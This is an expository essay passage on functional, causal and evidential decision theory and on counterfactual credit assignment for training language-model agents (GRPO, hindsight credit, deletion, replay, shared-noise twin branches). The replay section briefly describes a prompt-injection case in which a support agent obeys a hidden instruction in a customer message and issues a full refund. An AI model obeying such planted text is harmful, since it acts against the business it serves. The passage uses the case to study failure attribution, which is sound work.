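An interviewer who has read an agent's code can predict what the agent will do, and an exact copy of the agent will do the same thing without predicting anything. The agent's choice is correlated with the interviewer's prediction and the copy's choice but doesn't cause either. When the agent imagines choosing differently, it has to decide whether the prediction or the copy's choice would be different too.

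In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a version in which an agent plays against a twin who reasons exactly as she does. Suppose the players are two robots running the same deterministic program on the same input, and each cares only about its own money.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Robot cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
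| Robot defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A robot that follows CDT treats its copy's choice as fixed. Defecting then earns it $1,000 more whether the copy cooperates or defects, so both robots defect and each gets $1,000. David Lewis argued in 1979 that this problem has the same structure as Newcomb's.

Under EDT, a robot conditions on its own action. Its copy certainly does the same thing it does, so cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000, and both robots cooperate. Functional decision theory (FDT) gives the same two values for a different reason. Under FDT, the robot calculates what would follow if the program that both robots run returned "cooperate" and what would follow if it returned "defect".

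### One output in several places

Suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both work out 6288 + 1048 and show 7336. Neither affects the other, but if you imagine the sum coming to something else, you should imagine both displays changing. If both calculators are also pink, their colours aren't linked this way, since the Tokyo one would still be pink if the owner in Paris had bought a green one.

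Yudkowsky and Soares say that the two displays "subjunctively depend" on the same function. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes the link as logical rather than causal. FDT uses this kind of dependence where CDT uses causal dependence:

$$\text{CDT}(P, G, x) = \underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[V \mid do(\text{Act} = a),\ \text{Obs} = x\big]$$

$$\text{FDT}(P, G, x) = \underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[V \mid do\big(\text{FDT}(\underline{P}, \underline{G}, \underline{x}) = a\big)\big]$$

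$P$ is the agent's probabilities, $G$ is a graph of what depends on what, $x$ is what the agent has observed, and $V$ is the value of the outcome. Each formula picks the action $a$ with the highest expected value. The underlined variable stands for the output of the agent's own procedure in its model. CDT sets the agent's physical act and works out its effects. FDT sets the procedure's output, which changes everything that depends on it, including the acts of copies and the forecasts of anyone who has modelled the procedure accurately.

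FDT and EDT recommend different actions when the agent's action is correlated with an outcome that doesn't depend on her decision procedure. Suppose an agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is never wrong finds out whether the rumour is true. The predictor then sends the agent a letter asking for $1,000, but only if either the house is sound and the agent will pay, or it has termites and the agent won't pay. The letter explains this rule.

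An agent who follows EDT pays, because once she has the letter, paying is proof that the house is sound. Suppose the chance of termites is 1%. An agent who would pay gets the letter whenever the house is sound, and loses 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $10,990 on average. An agent who would refuse loses an average of only $10,000, all from termites. An agent who follows FDT refuses, because her decision procedure affects whether she gets a letter but not whether she has termites. An agent who follows CDT also refuses. The tickle defence doesn't help EDT here, since the agent would pay even if she knew her own motives perfectly.

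### Supposing that a program returned something else

If the robots' program returns "defect", then a conditional that begins "if this program returned 'cooperate' on this input" seems to be a counterpossible, meaning its "if" clause is impossible. Lewis's account makes every counterpossible true, so this one is true whether it ends "the copy would cooperate" or "the copy would defect".

Schwarz notes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that mathematicians reason in much the same way. They suppose that there is a largest prime, derive a contradiction, and accept that the contradiction would hold if there were a largest prime. If FDT's suppositions worked like this, supposing that FDT recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem would imply that the opaque box is empty, holds a million dollars, and holds a round square.

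Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory theory of counterpossibles FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They reply that mathematicians work out what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is presumably impossible. But those mathematicians don't yet know which one is impossible, whereas an agent that has already worked out its own output knows that any other output is.

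Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, sides with CDT but thinks FDT can survive this problem. One way to solve it is to let "my procedure" refer to whatever function I use in the imagined world, so that "if my procedure had returned 'cooperate'" describes something possible. Similarly, if runner number 7 won a race, "if the winning number had been even" doesn't require 7 to be even, because runner 8 could have won. Schwarz also wonders why FDT doesn't simply have the agent suppose that it is the kind of agent that would choose a given action.

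This reading suits people, who rarely know what function describes their decisions. But it doesn't fully settle the copy dilemma, because if one robot had a different program, its copy might still have the old one. To change both, we have to imagine that the company wrote a different program before installing it in the two robots. That is backtracking, and the answer depends on how far back we go.

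Letting "my procedure" vary also helps less when an agent is sure of its own code. Suppose a robot is certain that it runs program F and would still run F whatever F returned. Then "my procedure returns 'cooperate'" means the same as "F returns 'cooperate'", which is impossible if F returns "defect". Few people are in this position, but a program that can read its own source code might be, and researchers developed FDT partly for such programs.

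Kocurek's other answer is that an impossible supposition can still lead to proper probabilities. Schwarz doubts this because supposing that A is both true and false seems to give A and not-A probability 1 each, and the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1. Kocurek separates the agent's "not" from the theorist's. In the situation the agent imagines, the agent's sentences "A" and "not-A" may both be true. A theorist describing that situation still uses "not" in the ordinary way, and gives probability 0 to the claim that "A" isn't true there. The rules of probability hold because they apply to the theorist's claims.

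That makes it possible to calculate expected values, but the agent still needs a way to find the probabilities. Philosophers have proposed three kinds of account, each of which requires something more from the agent.

| Account | How it handles "if F returned 'cooperate'" | What the agent still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible worlds | Adds worlds where mathematics is different and looks at the closest ones | A ranking of impossible worlds |
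| Grounding | Adds mathematical facts to a causal model and sets one of them from outside | The arrows from mathematical facts to other facts |
| Reinterpretation | Changes what the words mean until the antecedent is true | A set of reasonable new meanings |

FDT's formula fits the grounding account best because it intervenes on a graph. But Yudkowsky and Soares have no method for learning which arrows run from a mathematical fact, which they call perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. Kocurek leans towards reinterpretation. For example, we could let "F" mean a program that returns "cooperate" here and otherwise behaves like F. Since "F" also describes the copy's program, the copy changes too. This avoids impossible worlds, but someone has to decide which new meanings are reasonable, and Kocurek accepts that this depends on context. Artificial agents might instead learn by trial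 which rankings or graphs give the best results in typical situations.

### Forgetting that you are in town

Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem shows that FDT also treats observations unusually. An agent is dying in a desert, and a driver offers a lift into town if the agent will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can tell with 99% accuracy whether a promise is sincere. Once the agent is in town, it gains nothing by paying, so an agent that follows CDT or EDT won't pay. The agent can foresee this in the desert, so it can't sincerely promise to pay, and the driver leaves it there.

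The 2026 post *Operationalizing FDT* uses a simpler version to work out what FDT's intervention has to do. The driver makes no mistakes, rescue is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1. In the agent's graph, an arrow runs from "my algorithm pays" to "I am in town". The agent can see that it is in town while it is still deciding whether to pay. In an ordinary causal model, an agent can't have observed anything downstream of an act it is still considering, because those effects lie in the future.

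If the agent holds that observation fixed, paying leaves it with 999 and refusing leaves it with 1,000. If it forgets the observation before setting its choice, paying is still worth 999, but refusing is worth 0 because the driver would have left it behind. The agent must also decide whether to cut the arrows that lead into its choice, as an ordinary intervention does, which makes four versions in all.

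| | Remember what is downstream | Forget what is downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the incoming arrows | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| Keep the incoming arrows | Doesn't pay (this is EDT) | Pays |

Cutting the incoming arrows makes no difference in the hitchhiker case, but it does in a variant of the termite letter. Early in life, an agent finds a proof that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money has no influence on whether it dies. If the agent keeps the arrows, it burns the money, because doing so is still a sign that it will live. If it cuts them, it keeps the $10. The post leaves the choice between these versions open, partly because it isn't clear how an agent could find such a proof if burning the money had no influence on whether it dies.

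Two parts of the procedure remain undefined. One is how to forget a fact without forgetting what it depends on. The hitchhiker has to forget that it is in town while remembering that the driver rescues only people who will pay. To forget a mathematical fact, an agent might go back to an earlier state of its beliefs, such as the earlier prices of a logical inductor.

The other is how to draw the graph. The post suggests testing which facts are independent of each other given others, as people do for ordinary causal graphs. This works only for facts the agent is still unsure about. For two facts it already knows, the agent could check whether a single argument for both is shorter than separate arguments for each, which would suggest a link. For now, the post's recipe starts with an intuitive guess at the graph, which the agent then checks and corrects.

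An agent that may have copies can also misjudge a bet by counting the copies twice. Suppose a company tosses a fair coin and switches on one robot if it lands heads and two identical robots if it lands tails. Each robot may take a bet that costs it $3 on heads and pays it $1 on tails. If the robots take the bet, together they lose $3 or win $2, an average loss of 50 cents. But a robot might count the second robot once in the probabilities, by giving tails a probability of 2/3 because tails produces twice as many robots, and again in the winnings, by treating both robots' winnings as the result of its choice. It would then expect to gain 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3, or about 33 cents. *Operationalizing FDT* avoids this by having the agent never update its probabilities on what it observes, though the post treats this rule as a patch.

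### The card Alice didn't get

An agent may even have to consider observations that its choice didn't influence. Garrabrant's *Counterfactual Mugging Poker Game* describes a game in which Alice gets a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then names a probability $p$ that the card is high. Alice loses $p^2$ dollars whatever the card is. Bob loses $p^2$ dollars if it is low and $(1-p)^2$ dollars if it is high. If Bob believes the card is high with probability $q$, his expected loss is $(1-q)p^2 + q(1-p)^2$, which is smallest when $p = q$, so he does best to be honest.

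Alice will play only once, and her card is low. If she shows it, Bob names 0 and she loses nothing. But Bob is good at working out how Alice thinks. If she is someone who shows low cards, he would know that a card she kept hidden was high, and she would lose a dollar.

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show low cards | $0 | $1 | 50 cents |
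| Never show a card | 25 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |

Before the deal, Alice would want to commit herself to never showing a card. If she is then dealt the low card, keeping to that policy costs her 25 cents, though the secrecy would have helped her only if she had the high card. *Embedded Agency* calls the thought "what if I had seen a high card?" an observation counterfactual. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent does whatever would have seemed wisest before it observed anything, so Alice doesn't show her card. This requires her earlier self to have foreseen every situation she could meet, which is difficult because a real agent keeps thinking of new ones.

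Forgetting only what is downstream of her choice isn't enough to make Alice keep quiet, because the card she was dealt didn't depend on how she chooses. The rule against updating on observations does make her keep quiet. But suppose a hard calculation had determined the card and Alice had worked out the answer. According to the post, its version of FDT would then also need a commitment to act as she would have wanted before she did the calculation.

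### Leaving money in plain sight

The strangest advice comes from a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, puts in the million only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees both boxes full. Agents that follow CDT or EDT take both, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. An agent that follows FDT takes only the million. It compares what each output would lead to before it looked, assuming that it would take both boxes if it found the larger one empty:

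$$\text{leave the thousand: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 990{,}010$$

$$\text{take both: } 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is the hitchhiker's problem with boxes, and that people who would pay the driver should leave the thousand.

Suppose someone demands $1 from you and threatens to reveal an indiscretion that would ruin you if you don't pay, and you will never be in a similar situation again. Under functional decision theory (FDT), you should refuse, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls such advice insane, because you are already being blackmailed and avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

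This example is a little less damaging to FDT than it sounds. Suppose ruin would cost you $1,000,000 and the blackmailer always targets people who would pay. Someone who pays then loses $1, while someone who refuses loses, on average, $1,000,000 times the chance that the blackmailer targets her by mistake. FDT recommends refusing only if that chance is below one in a million, so it recommends paying any realistic blackmailer who wants $1. If the blackmailer wants $1,000, though, the threshold is one in a thousand, and Schwarz's complaint still applies.

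Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. The argument that FDT makes agents richer doesn't settle the dispute either, because the result depends on whom we compare. Of two people who already hold the blackmailer's letter, the one who pays does better. Over a lifetime, someone known to refuse may do better because she gets fewer letters. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what agents do and not on how they decide. But they have no formal definition of fairness, and a causal decision theorist can object that in Newcomb's problem the outcome also depends on what is already in the box.

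In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the son probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends that he have children. He ends up miserable, while a man in his position who followed CDT would not be.

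Schwarz would rather build agents that follow CDT and care about others. In the copy dilemma, suppose each robot values its copy's money as much as its own. If the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth $2,000,000 and defecting $1,001,000. If the copy defects, cooperating is worth $1,001,000 and defecting $2,000. Cooperating is better in both cases. A delivery company could easily build its robots this way, since it wants them to serve the company's interests anyway.

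Copies of an agent that follows CDT can fail to coordinate even when they share a goal. *Operationalizing FDT* describes a case in which three copies of a deterministic agent run in identical circumstances, and each can press a button. The agent gets $1,000 if at least two copies press, and loses $1 for each copy that does, so it gains $997 if all three press. Each copy knows that the other two will act alike. If neither of them presses, its own press costs $1 and wins nothing. If both press, the $1,000 is already safe, and its own press again only costs $1. So an agent that follows CDT never presses. It would press if it thought there was more than a 0.1% chance that the other two would differ, because its own press might then win the $1,000.

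### How does the predictor do it?

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) defends CDT by asking how the predictor in Newcomb's problem could work. In one example, set in a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, the predictor uses church membership lists, library records or bowling scores, along with statistics about earlier participants, to predict people's choices with 80% accuracy. EDT values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000. Neal would take both because, whatever links people's bowling to their reasoning, taking one box won't change what the predictor put inside.

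Neal also describes an impersonal version, in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everybody, based on what most people in the population do. Either everyone finds the million or nobody does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers from the same population, even though each two-boxer expects to be poor and each one-boxer expects to be rich. Here nobody can argue for taking one box by pointing to rich one-boxers and poor two-boxers. FDT might well give the same answer as Neal about bowling scores, because they don't depend on the output of anyone's decision procedure. It could give a different answer if the people in the predictor's statistics reasoned very much as the agent does.

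To be almost always right, Neal argues, a predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts in detail. If such a simulation would be conscious, you can't tell whether you are the participant or the simulation. Suppose the chance of each is one half, and that you want the real participant to do well even if you are the simulation. If you are the simulation, taking one box puts $1,000,000 in the real box. If you are real, it costs you $1,000. CDT then favours one box by

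$$0.5 \times 1{,}000{,}000 - 0.5 \times 1{,}000 = \$499{,}500$$

By the same reasoning, an agent that followed CDT would pay the driver if she made her prediction by simulating its arrival in town.

This removes much of the conflict for humans, but less for programs. An interviewer may be able to prove what a program will do without running it, in which case the agent can't be a simulation. Neal notes that a predictor could duplicate an artificial agent exactly, but treats this as a separate problem whose answer may differ. The argument also doesn't lead to cooperation in the copy dilemma, because both robots are real and the agent gets $1,000 more by defecting, whichever one it is. Neal accepts that a self-interested player should defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

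An agent that follows CDT can also lose money to a fairly ordinary predictor. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* describes a seller who offers such an agent two boxes at $1 each, of which he may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are 75% accurate. She can't have predicted that he would buy both, so at least one box holds $3. Whatever the buyer believes, he must therefore think at least one of the boxes is 50% or more likely to be full. That makes it worth at least $1.50 to him, so he buys it. But the box he buys is full only a quarter of the time, so it is worth 75 cents on average and he loses an average of 25 cents. Neal's argument about simulations doesn't help him, because the seller doesn't need to simulate him to make her predictions.

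### How alike is alike enough?

*Embedded Agency* suggests that an agent could treat exact copies as fully under its control, with control falling off sharply for agents that are merely similar, and asks how that would work. Part of the answer depends on the payoffs. Suppose the other player in the copy dilemma runs the agent's own procedure on the same input with probability $s$, and otherwise chooses independently. Under FDT, cooperating is then better by

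$$1{,}000{,}000\,s - 1{,}000$$

so it pays as soon as $s$ is above 0.1%. Schwarz's version has less extreme stakes. Two prisoners get one year each if both stay silent and five each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. If an independent prisoner would confess half the time, staying silent is better only when $s$ is above 3/7, or about 43%.

It is harder to say what $s$ should be. Meulemans and colleagues measure how much information two agents' policies share, rather than asking whether the agents run the same procedure. One such measure is how much shorter a joint description of the agents' programs is than two separate ones. Two AI systems built on the same base model would share a lot, and so might two that had independently found the same solution to a task. Earlier researchers had instead given agents each other's source code or a single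 similarity score. Meulemans and colleagues' agents, which predict their own actions along with everything else, treat a choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, and so cooperate with an exact copy.

This approach needs no impossible suppositions, because the agent uses ordinary conditional probabilities. But it is a form of EDT, so it faces the usual objections, including the termite letter. The amount of information two agents share also doesn't show whether they will act alike. A robot that runs another robot's planner and then does the opposite shares nearly all of that robot's program, but the two never choose the same route. The agent has to learn the direction of the correlation as well as its strength.

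FDT has a different difficulty, because its formula changes the output for one exact input. Suppose two delivery robots have the same planner, but one has read a 70% chance of rain and the other 71%. The planner sends both over the bridge. Whether it would have sent the second robot through the tunnel if it had sent the first that way depends on how it works. If the planner compares the forecast with a threshold, the natural change is to move the threshold, and then both routes change. If it looks up each forecast in a table, changing the entry for 70% leaves the entry for 71% alone. Yet the two kinds of planner may give the same route for every forecast, which would make them the same mathematical function. Kocurek mentions that some purposes may require distinguishing algorithms by more than their inputs and outputs, and this seems to be one of them.

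Schwarz raises the same issue across different problems, asking whether FDT would still give its usual answers elsewhere if it gave a different answer here. If not, an agent might choose an action because of the benefits of a different action in a different situation.

People's choices are linked even more loosely. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ten voters who each receive $1,000,000 if all ten vote, which costs each of them $1,000. If all ten follow FDT and know that the others do too, each votes because she expects the others to reason as she does. Neal thinks that real elections are more like the impersonal Newcomb problem, where many vague influences make people's choices similar but nobody's choice determines anyone else's. An engineer could edit two robots' shared planner and see whether both change course, to test how closely they are linked. A voter can't run that test on the electorate,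 nor can a robot run it on itself while it is still choosing.

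## How do learning agents estimate the actions they did not take?

The people who train a robot can restore a saved state from one of its runs, change a single action and let the robot continue from there. This is called replay, and it is the closest engineers can get to observing what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. Replay takes a lot of computing time, so many training methods re-run only part of the alternative or estimate how it would have gone.

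Reinforcement learning trains an agent by making actions that led to good scores more likely, but a long run often ends in only one score. An agent that repairs software may take a hundred steps and then learn only whether the program passes its tests. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps led to the result. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026 on credit assignment for language models.

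Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, does little to estimate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently at a given step. It runs the agent several times on the same task and gives every step in a run the same credit, which is the run's score minus the group's average (usually rescaled by the spread of the scores). If one run in four succeeds, scoring 1 while the others score 0, each of its steps gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 before any rescaling, including searches that found nothing. Each step in the other three runs gets −0.25, including correct ones. These errors eventually average out, since useless searches also occur in failed runs, but that can take a very large number of runs.

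A better measure of what a step was worth is its advantage:

$$A(h, a) = Q(h, a) - V(h)$$

Here $h$ is the history up to the step, $Q(h, a)$ is the average final score if the agent takes action $a$ and then continues as usual, and $V(h)$ is the average final score over all the actions it might have taken then. The agent took only one of them, so $V(h)$ depends mostly on runs that never happened.

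### Guessing how the alternative would have gone

The cheapest methods re-run nothing. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, show a language model the successful end of its own run and calculate how probable each of its actions becomes once it has that information. The idea rests on a ratio that Bayes' rule lets us write in two ways:

$$\frac{P(a \mid h, \text{success})}{P(a \mid h)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid h, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid h)}$$

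Suppose an agent, from a certain point, takes the tunnel in 40% of all its runs but 60% of its successful ones. Runs through the tunnel then succeed 1.5 times as often as the average run (60% divided by 40%). If the history includes everything that influenced the choice, this ratio also measures the tunnel's causal effect.

That argument requires the true frequencies, which Tan and colleagues don't have. They replace the numerator of the left-hand ratio with the model's own probabilities after it has seen the ending, and the denominator with the average of the same quantity over all the steps in the run. An action therefore gets extra credit for fitting a known ending, which a lucky guess can do as well as a sound decision. The method still improved training, so a signal can evidently be good enough to learn from without accurately estimating what would have happened. With a 7-billion-parameter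 model, success rose from 77.6% under GRPO to 91.4% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

Relying on such guesses is riskier when deciding what went wrong in a single run. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, asked a language model to pick the step to blame in 70 runs of a coding agent. They varied only whether the model was shown what happened after the step it was scoring. When it was, the blame moved later in 59 of the 70 runs, and the average shift was more than half the length of the run. Using later events can be legitimate, and Pearl's method uses them to infer the background conditions, but the judge seems to have used them differently. Of the steps it chose, 90% opened or revealed one of the right files, compared with 41% of all steps, and it favoured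 the later ones among them.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, compared predicting the outcomes of alternative actions with re-running them. In their system, one language model writes a plan and another uses it to solve a maths problem. They sampled several alternative plans and ranked them by average score over 16 re-runs each. Two such rankings, made separately, had a correlation of 0.73. A ranking from only four re-runs per plan had a correlation of 0.69 with the 16-re-run reference, while a model trained on the same runs to predict the scores had a correlation of 0.29.

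### Deleting a step

Deleting something is a simple way to find out what it contributed. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes hiding one sentence of a model's reasoning at a time and measuring how much less probable the model's answer becomes. The procedure finds the sentence whose removal lowers that probability most, then the earlier sentence that most affects that one, and so on back to the source text. This shows which sentences the answer depends on, but not what the model would have written in place of a hidden sentence, which might have been the same point in other words.

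Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, estimate an agent's contribution by removing that agent. A "Thinker" writes out some reasoning and a "Solver" gives the final answer. To credit the Thinker, they have the Solver answer alone and subtract the Solver's solo score from the team's score. If the Solver gets the answer right either way, the Thinker gets no credit.

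Compared with giving both agents the same reward under GRPO, this raised accuracy on 500 maths problems by 1 to 2.2 percentage points for all four models tested. Results on other problems were mixed. On a set of 40 competition problems, three models improved by 10 to 15 points and the fourth fell by 12.5 points, or five problems. The new method also used some extra computation in the comparison.

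Deletion has a more basic limitation, because an agent rarely has the option of doing nothing. Deleting the robot's choice of the bridge leaves it with no route. Li, Tian and colleagues couldn't delete the Solver either, since there would be no answer to score. Chen and colleagues add that deleting a message changes what every later agent reads, often to something it would never see in practice. The resulting error is the same for every message the agent might have sent at that point, so it doesn't change which message looks best. But it can distort comparisons between agents, and more runs won't remove it.

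### Replaying a run from the middle

Replay tries another action in a restored copy, unlike random exploration, which tries it in the real world. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses replay to find out why an agent failed. In one example, a customer-support agent receives a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The harm happens when the agent issues the refund, but it made the decision one step earlier.

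Shah treats the run as a structural causal model. At step $k$ the agent has a state $s_k$, which contains its instructions and everything it has read so far. It samples an action $a_k$ from its policy, and a tool returns a result $o_k$, which becomes part of the next state. The outcome is a function of the whole run. An investigator can intervene on the action, the tool's result, the earlier history or the model itself. She can also resample the action from the same policy to see whether the outcome depended on that draw.

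Because the agent's later choices are also random, Shah re-runs each alternative many times and reports the share of bad outcomes with a confidence interval.

Re-running from an early step also redraws all the random events that came later, and repeating the re-runs doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a run has three steps, only the second affects the outcome, and the agent gets it wrong 30% of the time, including in the recorded run. If we redraw step 3, the outcome is still bad every time. If we redraw step 2, the outcome is bad only 30% of the time. Redrawing step 1 gives the same 30%, because the agent then gets a fresh try at step 2. The irrelevant first step therefore looks as responsible for the bad outcome as the second.

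Shah's remedy is to blame the *latest* step at which resampling still makes a clear difference. This gives the right answer here, but it is less convincing when a late step could have repaired an earlier mistake. If the refund system had shown an "are you sure?" prompt and the agent would have backed out 40% of the time, the rule would assign blame to the agent's response to the prompt rather than its decision to refund. That helps an engineer find the last place to stop a failure, but the failure may have begun earlier.

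Suppose an outcome is bad only if the agent gets two steps wrong, each with probability 0.3, and it got both wrong. If we redraw both steps, the chance of a bad outcome falls from 1 to 0.09, so together the two mistakes account for 0.91. If we redraw only one step and keep the other mistake, the chance falls from 1 to 0.3, so each mistake seems to account for 0.7. These two shares add up to 1.4, which is more than the 0.91 that the mistakes account for together.

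The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, solves this by averaging over the orders in which one could put the mistakes back. Restoring a mistake first raises the chance of failure from 0.09 to 0.3, and restoring it second raises it from 0.3 to 1:

$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.3 - 0.09) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.3) = 0.455$$

The two shares now add up to 0.91. In Shah's test on an artificial model with this structure, the estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, with about 0 for an irrelevant third step.

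Shah checked the method only on artificial cases where the right answer was known. On real coding tasks, he and colleagues studied an agent that had to find which files in a program needed changing. They estimated the effects of 190 steps using 1,901 replays, which took 12.7 hours. Only 5.3% of the effects were statistically significant at the usual threshold, about what chance alone would produce, and none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The variability of outcomes differed greatly between tasks, but the position of a step explained almost none of it. The steps may still have mattered, because the study could have detected only very large effects. With eight replays from each point, a success rate near one half has a standard error of about 18 percentage points.

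Replay also depends on restoring everything that affects what happens next. This is easy in Chen and colleagues' teams, because each agent reads only text that the system has recorded. But a live website or a robot's surroundings may have changed in ways the system did not record. Zhang points out that even feeding a model the same text again is not quite the same as resuming its exact internal state, and recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to measure how much they differ.

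### Checking a few guesses by replay

Replaying every step of every run would take far too much compute for training. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a predictor that needs little compute to estimate the credit for each step, then check a random selection of steps by replay. For each selected step, they restore the agent's tools to their earlier state twice, once to take the original action and once to take an alternative. The same fixed agent finishes both runs.

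If $d$ is the predicted credit, $D$ the difference between the two final scores and $q$ the probability of checking that step, the step's credit is

$$\hat{\Delta} = d + \frac{S}{q}(D - d)$$

where $S$ is 1 if they check the step and 0 if they don't. Suppose the prediction is 0.2, the replay would show a difference of 1, and they check one such step in four. An unchecked step gets 0.2 and a checked one gets 0.2 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.4. The average is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 3.4 = 1, which is correct even though the prediction was poor. The example also shows the price of this correction, since occasional steps get very large credits that can throw training off.

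Meng and colleagues trained agents to answer questions that require several linked facts, such as where the founder of a museum was born. An agent scored only if its answer was right and it cited all the supporting passages. Over eight training runs, the agents averaged 56.7% on one set of questions and 36.8% on a harder set. A comparison method with the same access to replays but without the correction averaged 52.5% and 33.0%.

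The improvement built up slowly. After a single update from identical data, the differences were 0.12 and 0.36 points, too small to distinguish from zero. For the same amount of ordinary training experience, the method used about twice as much computation as training on the final score alone. On the harder questions, it did worse than both Chen and colleagues' method and plain uniform replay at the largest computing budget all the methods shared. The method also can't correct for a bad scorer. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the scoring labels, its result on the harder questions fell from 36.8% to 30.2%.

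### The same luck in both branches

Suppose a search agent has a 55% chance of success with one query and a 45% chance with another. If we run each query once with independent luck, the better one wins 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 30% of the time, the worse one wins 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 20% of the time, and otherwise they tie. If both runs could have exactly the same luck, the better query would win 10% of the time and they would tie the other 90%. The average difference is 10 percentage points in both cases, but the second comparison is much less noisy.

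Balke and Pearl described the general idea in 1994 and called it a twin network. A twin network contains two copies of a causal model, one for what happened and one for the alternative, and both use the same background conditions.

A language model's luck lies in how it picks each word. The Gumbel-max construction separates that luck from the model's probabilities. For each possible word $v$, the computer draws a random number $u_v$ between 0 and 1, turns it into noise $g_v$, and adds the noise to the logarithm of the word's probability. It then picks the word with the highest total:

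$$g_v = -\ln(-\ln u_v), \qquad \text{word} = \underset{v}{\operatorname{argmax}}\,\big(\ln p_v + g_v\big)$$

This picks each word with probability $p_v$. To replay a choice in a different context, we change the probabilities and keep the noise the same. Suppose the noise is 0.8 for "continue", 0.3 for "check" and 1.1 for "stop".

| Context | Total for "continue" | Total for "check" | Total for "stop" | Word |
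|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | −0.51 + 0.8 = 0.29 | −1.20 + 0.3 = −0.90 | −2.30 + 1.1 = −1.20 | continue |
| Slightly different (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | −0.69 + 0.8 = 0.11 | −0.92 + 0.3 = −0.62 | −2.30 + 1.1 = −1.20 | continue |
| Very different (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | −2.30 + 0.8 = −1.50 | −0.22 + 0.3 = 0.08 | −2.30 + 1.1 = −1.20 | check |

A small change in the probabilities usually doesn't change the word. Averaged over all possible noise, the first two contexts produce the same word 89% of the time with shared noise, compared with 43% with separate noise. So when a decision makes little difference, the two branches tend to produce the same words and reach the same outcome.

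In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) use this method to train agents that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. The search tool and the grader are deterministic, so the only randomness is in the agent's choice of words. The noise for each word depends on its turn, line and position, so later turns keep the noise they had in the original run even if the alternative query is three words longer. When the researchers instead used one random seed for the whole run, a single extra word shifted all the later noise, and the correlation between the paired runs' outcomes fell from 0.57 to 0.29.

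To test the credits themselves, they estimated the true advantage of 1,036 decisions, using 128 runs for each. They then counted how often each method assigned the wrong sign to a decision that mattered, rewarding a bad choice or punishing a good one.

| Method | Credits with the wrong sign |
|---|---|
| One score for the whole run (GRPO) | 31.8% |
| One alternative branch with its own luck | 21.7% |
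| Two fresh runs from each turn boundary | 18.6% |
| One alternative branch with the same luck | 6.9% |

Across seven sets of questions, the smaller of the two main models averaged 42.7% correct with shared randomness, 40.3% with separate randomness at the same budget, and 37.4% with GRPO. Most of the gain over GRPO came from questions that need several searches.

### Is it really the same luck?

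If a program picks its words by the Gumbel-max construction, the noise is actually part of the program, so what it would have written with the same noise and a different query is as definite as the output of any other calculation. But the program could have picked its words another way with the same probabilities. It could have laid them along a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and picked the word at a random point. Suppose that point is 0.55 and the context changes from the original to the slightly different one. The word changes from "continue" to "check" if "continue" comes first on the line, but stays "continue" if "check" comes first and "continue" second.

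We can't tell from the words alone which construction is right, for the same reason that we couldn't distinguish the two models of the hidden coin by experiment. When He and colleagues write a coding agent's decisions in Gumbel-max form, they are making a modelling assumption, one that would be much bolder for a person's decisions or a patient's recovery.

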